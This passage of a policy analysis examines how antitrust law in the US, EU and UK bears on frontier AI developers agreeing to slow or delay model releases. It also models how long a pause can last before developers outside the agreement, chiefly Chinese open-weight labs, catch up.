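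Courts have sometimes been more flexible. In 1993 a federal appeals court reviewed an agreement among elite universities not to outbid one another for students with financial aid. It told the trial judge to consider the universities' claim that the agreement freed money for poorer students. But universities are nonprofits, and companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars could not expect courts to be as sympathetic.

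### Earlier cases about timing

In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of holding back pollution controls by agreeing not to compete in developing them and agreeing on when to install them. The companies settled without admitting guilt. Unlike the carmakers, who allegedly delayed a safer product, AI developers would be delaying a product to make it safer. Still, the case shows that prosecutors can treat an agreement about the pace of innovation as a restraint of trade, even if it never mentions prices.

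In *Jung v. AAMC*, filed in 2002, three doctors sued the medical match, which assigns new doctors to hospitals on a single date, along with the Association of American Medical Colleges and a number of hospitals. They argued that residents who get only one offer cannot use a competing offer to bargain for better pay, and that the hospitals had also shared information about salaries. In February 2004 the judge allowed the main claims to go ahead.

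Congress ended the case two months later with a section of a pension funding law. Under that section, running or joining a medical match does not violate the antitrust laws, and plaintiffs cannot use participation in a match as evidence of a conspiracy. It applied to pending cases, so the judge dismissed the suit in August. The section does not protect hospitals that agree with one another on residents' pay.

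The match had operated for 50 years before the doctors sued, so a long and useful history does not guarantee protection from a lawsuit. Niederle and Roth's finding that gastroenterologists' pay did not seem to depend on a match might have helped the hospitals at trial, but Congress acted before the judge could weigh such evidence.

Colleges fared worse in 2019, when the Justice Department challenged the National Association for College Admission Counseling's code of ethics. The code told colleges to stop recruiting students who had committed elsewhere by May 1. It also limited the recruitment of transfer students and forbade colleges to reward applicants for committing early, for example with better housing or more financial aid. The department argued that these rules kept students from getting better offers. The association repealed them in September, and in December it settled the government's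 suit by promising not to bring them back.

An economist worried about unraveling would have found the ban on early rewards sensible, since it made early commitments less attractive. The government objected because the ban also made those commitments less generous. Rules that give the other side of the market more choice are easier to defend. For example, a right for AI customers to cancel a contract after a rival's launch would increase competition. A promise by developers not to approach one another's customers, however, would look much like the May 1 rule.

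### Paying a rival to wait

The Supreme Court considered payments for delay in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). Solvay sold AndroGel, a testosterone drug, under a patent that lasted until 2021. Several companies wanted to sell cheaper copies and argued that the patent was invalid or did not cover their products. Solvay sued them, then settled. The companies agreed to stay off the market until August 2015, and Solvay agreed to pay one of them $12 million, another $60 million, and Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The companies said the money was for services such as promoting AndroGel to doctors.

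The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, argued that courts should presume such deals illegal. The Court chose case-by-case review instead. It reasoned that a patent holder who pays a challenger far more than a lawsuit would cost may be sharing its monopoly profits to avoid competition. A smaller payment, or one for services of real value, might be acceptable.

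A payment from one AI developer to another to delay a model would be harder to justify than Solvay's. If Solvay's patent was valid, the copies would have had to wait until 2021 anyway. An AI developer has no patent that could keep a rival's model off the market, so it would be buying a delay it had no legal right to demand. A court might well treat the deal as automatically illegal.

The arrangement in which a developer that releases early pays a waiting rival $0.6 billion has the same weakness. If it works, no money changes hands, but customers still wait because the developers have agreed to penalize competition. Sharing profits would raise similar objections, and large stakes in rivals would also fall under merger law. These legal problems are a serious drawback of the compensation schemes that cost taxpayers nothing.

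A government that pays developers to wait avoids the competition-law problem if it makes a separate contract with each one. An independent insurer could do the same. A pooled fund would be safer if the government set the payments and waiting periods, because rivals who set them together would be agreeing on how long to stay off the market.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, making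 subscriptions worth less. They want triple damages and a court order against the agreement.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint based almost entirely on public evidence, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk and went ahead.

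In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, asking each to impose restrictions on rival cinemas. Each distributor could see who else had received it. There was no proof that the distributors had discussed it with one another, but the Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each had gone along with a plan it knew required all of them. Companies can therefore form an agreement by acting on a public invitation.

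But the distributors had changed their contracts. In September 2026 the AI executives endorsed a general idea with no date, limit on computing power or penalty. Google released new models in October and November. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra ten days after the suit began, and Anthropic later announced a six-week delay, but each company gave its own safety reasons. The plaintiffs would have to connect these decisions to an agreement and show that subscribers lost something. Lehane's remark may help them more than the essays, since it could lead to the companies' private messages.

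The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and under the 1978 decision they may not need to. They also accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption, which competitors have long been free to do together. No ruling had been reported by early December, which is unsurprising for a case less than three months old.

### The request for an exemption

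AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A "moat" is business slang for protection from competitors, so the administration was in effect accusing the companies of trying to protect their position. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the companies' sincerity because they were seeking more safety rules and an exemption at the same time.

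Some members of Congress had begun working on a narrower exemption before Amodei's essay. Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, proposed one in June 2026 in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured one in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. In July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026).

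The Schiff–Banks bill would allow companies to agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing certain risks, including help with weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure and the loss of human control over AI. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand, naming the risk and describing the restriction. If sued, they would have to prove their good faith and purpose. The government could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to make the risks worse overall.

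Latta's version gave companies less protection. It covered exchanges of information and assistance for coordinating a delay, while the later Schiff–Banks bill expressly protects agreements. It required notice to the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and either agency could have removed the protection by finding that the companies were acting in bad faith, whereas under the Schiff–Banks bill the government has to make its case in court.

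The phrase "exclusive purpose" could cause trouble because a delay can also increase profits. In the earlier example, each developer earns $0.5 billion more if both wait than if both rush. A plaintiff could argue that this gain was the real purpose of the delay. The developers could answer that they split the market equally either way, so the whole gain comes from fewer accidents. That answer would be much weaker if the delay also let them keep charging high prices for their old models.

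### The case for and against

The best argument for an exemption is that legal uncertainty discourages even useful cooperation. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000, and had not replaced them by August 2026. In testimony quoted in a Just Security article, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, said its members were cautious about even discussing how to detect distillation, in which a rival trains its model on the outputs of theirs. He said they had not discussed how to stop it because of antitrust concerns. People who helped develop the proposal behind the bill wrote the article, so they are not neutral, but Meserole's account is specific.

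Congress has removed a similar obstacle before. In 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies still worried about private lawsuits, and 20 months later Congress passed an antitrust exemption. An agency's reassurance might not be enough for AI either, since the plaintiffs in Buist are private citizens.

An exemption would also help show whether legal risk is the real reason companies don't coordinate. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI says in a press release from Senator Banks's office (2026) that companies able to coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent". OpenAI's talks with two rivals suggest that legal risk does not prevent all coordination, but talking about safety carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a release date.

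In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to organize safety talks without one. Some suspicion is reasonable, because industries have often used safety as a reason to keep out competitors, and the companies asking for this exemption already lead the market. They could agree on a pace that suits them and claim it was chosen for safety.

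The Schiff–Banks bill answers part of this objection by putting the burden of proof on the companies. However, it keeps their notices to the government secret, so customers and smaller developers might not learn that an agreement existed, let alone whether it was reasonable. Publishing a summary of each notice would take little effort, though some details of a dangerous capability would have to stay secret. The bill also doesn't set an end date for a delay or require outside evaluators to check that developers use the time for safety work. Adding these two requirements would make the bill harder to abuse.

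Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on November 17, opposed an exemption. The most common view was that existing law can handle genuine safety cooperation but that agency guidance would help. One expert thought Congress would probably write a bad exemption, but had little confidence in the agencies either. Another pointed to the engineers' case and objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because other social goals would soon demand the same treatment. At least one would accept an exemption. The Chamber does not name the respondents or say how many there were, so the survey is more useful for its arguments than for its totals.

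The experts are probably right about shared tests and warnings but less convincing about a common release date. If *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* bars courts from weighing public safety, ordinary review cannot approve a delay that mainly benefits people outside the market, however well the agencies explain the law. That decision has to come from a body with the power to put safety ahead of competition, which in the United States is mainly Congress.

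### The available routes

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to cooperate under current law than the debate about a waiver suggests. How much room depends on what they want to agree on.

A developer can always act alone, including by promising to stop if its own tests find a dangerous capability. But if it offers to pause when its rivals do, and they accept, the pause is an agreement between competitors.

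Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, but in 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests about the COVID-19 pandemic within a week, so the delay partly reflects their priorities. Neither kind of letter stops customers or state governments from suing.

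A standards body could decide which tests a model should pass, and each developer could choose when to test its models. One respondent in the Chamber's survey favored this approach. A 2004 law stops courts from treating such a body's standard-setting as automatically illegal, and spares the body triple damages if it notifies the government, but it does not give the same protection to the companies that take part. Companies can also capture a standards body. Makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring once packed a meeting with new members and won a 394 to 390 vote to keep plastic pipe out of a national safety code. They lost the resulting lawsuit, which reached the Supreme Court in 1988.

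The government could order every developer to wait, as Amodei wants Congress to do. Developers that obey a law have not made an agreement, so section 1 is no obstacle. Official encouragement alone does not protect companies that make an agreement. In 1940 the Supreme Court held oil companies liable for propping up gasoline prices, even though they said that federal officials had known and approved. A voluntary agreement with the White House would therefore give little protection to companies that used it to coordinate their release dates.

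| Route | Payments for waiting | Common date or waiting period | Conditional pause | Protection from private suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acting alone | From a government or insurer, but not from a rival | No | Only if it depends on the developer's own tests | Strong |
| Agency review letter | Unlikely between rivals | Possible for a short, narrow delay | Possible for a specific danger | None |
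| Standards body | No | Common tests, but not a common date | Common warning signs, with each developer deciding when to stop | Limited |
| Government order | Yes, from public funds | Yes | Yes | Strong for what the order requires |
| Schiff–Banks bill | Unclear | Yes, for a listed risk | Yes, with notice beforehand | A defense that the companies must prove |

The bill does not mention payments. It allows companies to give each other "assistance", including "other resources", and lawyers could argue over whether that includes money. But a developer that collected half a billion dollars for waiting would struggle to prove that safety was its exclusive purpose. If Congress wants rivals to compensate each other, it should explicitly allow payments and limit the amounts.

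Conditional pauses work better, provided developers plan ahead. They could tell the Justice Department beforehand what would trigger a pause and how long it would last, then stop as soon as an evaluator confirmed the danger. Waiting until then to write the notice would delay the pause.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement.

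The same article allows an agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains. Safer models could count as better products, but the developers would have to prove that the agreement meets all these conditions. The EU's top antitrust enforcer has not encouraged such attempts, and says that competition in AI mitigates risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Law360 also reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

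British law has similar rules, but the UK competition authority's 2023 guidance on climate agreements lets companies count the benefits of lower emissions to everyone in the country, including people who never buy the product. The guidance does not cover AI. If the authority extended the same approach to catastrophic risks, developers could defend a joint delay by citing the protection it gives people who don't use their products.

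## Developers who stay outside the agreement

Developers that agree to wait cannot make everyone else wait, even if every competition authority in America and Europe permits their agreement. An outsider that keeps working can take their customers or overtake their technology. How long the members can safely wait depends on their lead over the strongest outsider.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose that the members stop improving their models completely. Let L be the time the strongest outsider would need to reach their current level. Let m be the lead they still want when they resume, which must at least cover the time it takes to notice a rival catching up and restart work. A delay of length W is safe if

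W ≤ L − m.

With a six-month lead and a one-month margin, the members can pause for five months. If the lead shrinks to two months, they can pause for only one, and a three-month pause would leave them a month behind.

Slowing down uses up a lead more gradually than stopping. If the members work at a fraction p of the outsider's speed, the limit becomes

W ≤ (L − m)/(1 − p).

At half the outsider's speed, a six-month lead allows ten months of slower work and a two-month lead allows two.

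Members lose less of their lead over outside developers by delaying releases than by halting training. If they hold back every finished model for six weeks but continue their research, the lead that customers see shrinks by six weeks and then stays the same. Each halt in training shortens the lead further.

The strongest developer outside a voluntary agreement may be another American company. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if one of them refused to join, the agreement might allow almost no safe delay. An American law could bind them all, and the strongest outsider would then probably be Chinese.

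An outsider can also win customers before it catches up technically. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one comparison of text answers and cost 40 percent less. Most Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and adapt. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. The members' lead in the market may therefore be much shorter than their technical lead.

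### How far behind the outsiders are

Researchers usually measure the gap by taking the best Chinese or open-weight model and finding when an American or closed model first did as well. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests and accounts for their difficulty. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, applied its own combined measure to DeepSeek's V4 model, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

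The time followers will need to reach today's best model is the more useful figure for planning a pause. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated both figures. To estimate the time needed, the analyst extrapolated the recent progress of Moonshot and its Chinese rival Z.AI until they match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April.

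| Comparison | Period | Estimated lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese and American models, general ability (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 and American models (Digital Watch) | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Kimi K3 and American models, looking backward (scaling01) | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
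| Moonshot and Z.AI reaching Mythos Preview, looking forward (scaling01) | From April 2026 | 6.6 to 12.5 months |

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cyberattack skills.

Some estimates of China's AI gap with the US are much lower. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that Kimi K3 showed China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at about 3 percent, but a small difference in scores can take many months to close. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well below the latest American models on the harder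 task of developing working cyberattacks.

The published figures probably understate the lead. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap between open and closed models looks almost half as large on public tests as on private ones. Most of the estimates also count from a model's release, but developers have their best models before then. Anthropic's staff, for example, could use a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch.

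For late 2026, four to eight months is a reasonable estimate of the lag, measured by how long ago American models were at the same level. Catching up would probably take longer, because American progress has sped up. Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was about six months behind, but noted that "the months are denser now".

### Whether followers would slow down too

Outsiders learn from members, partly through distillation (training on the answers of members' models), so the members' lead can change during a pause. If Chinese companies depend heavily on learning from American ones, an American pause would also slow them down. They could still copy the models already on the market, but they would need more discoveries of their own to surpass those models.

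A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026) reports that Moonshot credited Kimi K3's performance to its own improvements in the model's architecture. Anthropic says it has seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that look like distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI among the companies involved. The count doesn't measure how much the models improved as a result.

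Delays in November 2026 suggest that distilling American models saves Chinese developers a good deal of time. Z.AI missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed Moonshot, which began distilling models from Google and Meta. These accounts come from a few unnamed people.

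The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If China would need only four to eight months at its present speed, the group is assuming that a halt would slow it to between one-third and two-thirds of that speed. *America First* makes a similar argument, acknowledges that it is speculative, and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. Without such a measurement, planning a pause on the assumption that China would need the full year would be unwise.

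Outsiders could also speed up. They might win customers, investment and researchers from the members, and their own models might start doing much of their research. A safe delay calculated from an outsider's past speed would then be too long.

### How much of the lead to spend

Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead. In a 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he said that a country two years ahead might spend six months of its lead on safety. By the same proportion, a six-month lead would allow about six weeks, the same length as the delay his company, Anthropic, announced in November. Anthropic has called for export controls and curbs on distillation to protect the lead, including in a May 2026 essay arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states.

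David Sacks and other opponents of a slowdown warn that rivals will catch up. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, takes Trump's side in the dispute. Kimi K3's launch gives some support to the warning about rivals, because many American officials and executives had believed that China was six to 12 months behind. A government that had started a long pause because of that belief could have found in a single day that it had much less time.

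The AI Futures Project thinks a domestic slowdown is worthwhile even if China never joins. The United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, and China might choose to slow down for its own safety. The group also argues that American companies cannot yet keep a determined government from stealing their models, so if these companies race to build superhuman AI, China could have it soon afterward. Slowing down while improving security might therefore leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

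The United States also has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, according to Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), and could use it to regain speed after a pause. Parrack acknowledges that export controls might fail, or that China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs separate. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that current safety demands would slow American progress by only 1 to 2 percent, but a pause of several months would slow it far more.

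Much of the disagreement is about the size of the margin, m. Someone who thinks a lost lead can never be regained wants a margin nearly as large as the lead, which leaves almost no time to wait, while someone who expects American companies to recover quickly can accept a margin of a month or two. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) challenges the assumption behind a large margin by asking how a slight advantage in AI models would become military domination.

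The evidence supports a joint halt of several weeks, or perhaps two or three months if someone closely monitors developers outside the agreement, but not a year. Six waits of the two to three months Amodei recommends would total 12 to 18 months, which would use up even the AI Futures Project's estimate of the lead over those developers.

### What Chinese officials and companies have said

Chinese officials have said more about safety than about slowing down. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver cannot accelerate confidently unless the brakes work. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that both governments have expressed concern about the technology. But at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. According to a US official, they said they were open to acting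 against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, was one of the 16 companies that made safety promises in Seoul in 2024. Later that year, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed their own safety commitments on matters such as testing and transparency. No leading Chinese developer has publicly offered to slow down if its American rivals do.

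### Making it less profitable to stay out

In the earlier example with three developers, C earned $3.5 billion by staying out of a pause and $3 billion by joining. C would join if membership gave it a benefit worth more than $0.5 billion that it could not get outside.

Access to chips is one possible incentive for outside developers to join a pause. Under a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, Chinese companies need a license to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centers (above roughly the equivalent of 750 Nvidia H100 chips). Moonshot, which rents most of its computing power abroad, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely. The rule slows outsiders but gives them no reason to join a pause. The US government could give them one by offering licenses to developers that admit evaluators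 and stop training when the members do.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in those chemicals with countries that have not joined. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, although cheaper substitutes also helped. With AI, the threat of trade restrictions will weaken as Chinese chips improve, and Z.AI already runs a data center on them. Licenses would also make Chinese developers stronger competitors once the pause ended.

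Governments could refuse to buy AI services from developers outside the agreement, and cloud companies could refuse to host those services. That would do little against open-weight models, because users can run them on their own computers. The US government's voluntary framework for testing models before release doesn't cover open-weight models either, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

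Better security reduces what outsiders can copy, but only if all the leading companies improve it. Moonshot's move to Google's and Meta's models suggests that one or two poorly protected companies can undo much of the others' work. An agreement should therefore require every member to protect its models from theft and detect large-scale copying.

Bringing Chinese developers into the agreement would do the most to lengthen a safe pause. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years, while a purely American slowdown could gain about one. But the American and Chinese governments would have to agree on inspectors and find a way to detect secret data centers. If the agreement collapsed, members could also make dangerously fast progress with the computing power they had left unused.

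Even a wide agreement can't recall open-weight models that have already been released. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Epoch AI found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. A software company with early access to a closed model therefore has a deadline for fixing its software, even if every member of the agreement keeps waiting to deploy.

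### Ending the delay when an outsider catches up

An agreement could end a pause automatically once an outsider's model came within a set distance of the members' models. If testing the outsider's model took two weeks and restarting work took another two, the pause would have to end while members still had a lead of at least four weeks. Government testers can finish preliminary tests in two weeks. They published preliminary results on Kimi K3 within 11 days of its launch, before its planned open-weight release.

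The choice of test can determine when a pause ends. At launch, Kimi K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building website front ends but was well behind in developing cyberattacks. A trigger based on front-end work would have ended a pause immediately. Private tests of the most dangerous capabilities would be harder to game and would give a better reason to resume.

Outsiders may also have stronger models that they have not released, and the margin has to allow for these. Moonshot launched major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so a trigger that counted only public releases could have missed nearly six months of progress.

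When the trigger is reached, members don't have to return to full speed. If they match the outsider's pace, p equals one and their lead stops shrinking. Each member should still have to test its own models, because an outsider's progress doesn't make those models safer. The agreement's security rules must also stay in force throughout, or a member that wanted to resume could let an outsider copy its models to set off the trigger.

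The gastroenterologists had an easier problem, because applicants could resign from jobs they had accepted early. AI customers could have a similar right to leave an outsider without penalty and return to a member after the pause. Governments would have to require this, since an outsider has no reason to offer it. The right would protect the members' sales but not their technical lead, because an outsider keeps its better models even if its customers leave.

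Outsiders can also do more damage in AI than in gastroenterology. The few programs outside the gastroenterology match hired hardly anyone, but a single AI developer outside a pause could serve millions of customers. Letting customers leave is therefore useful mainly when the outsider is well behind. If the outsider is close to catching up, members need the exit trigger.
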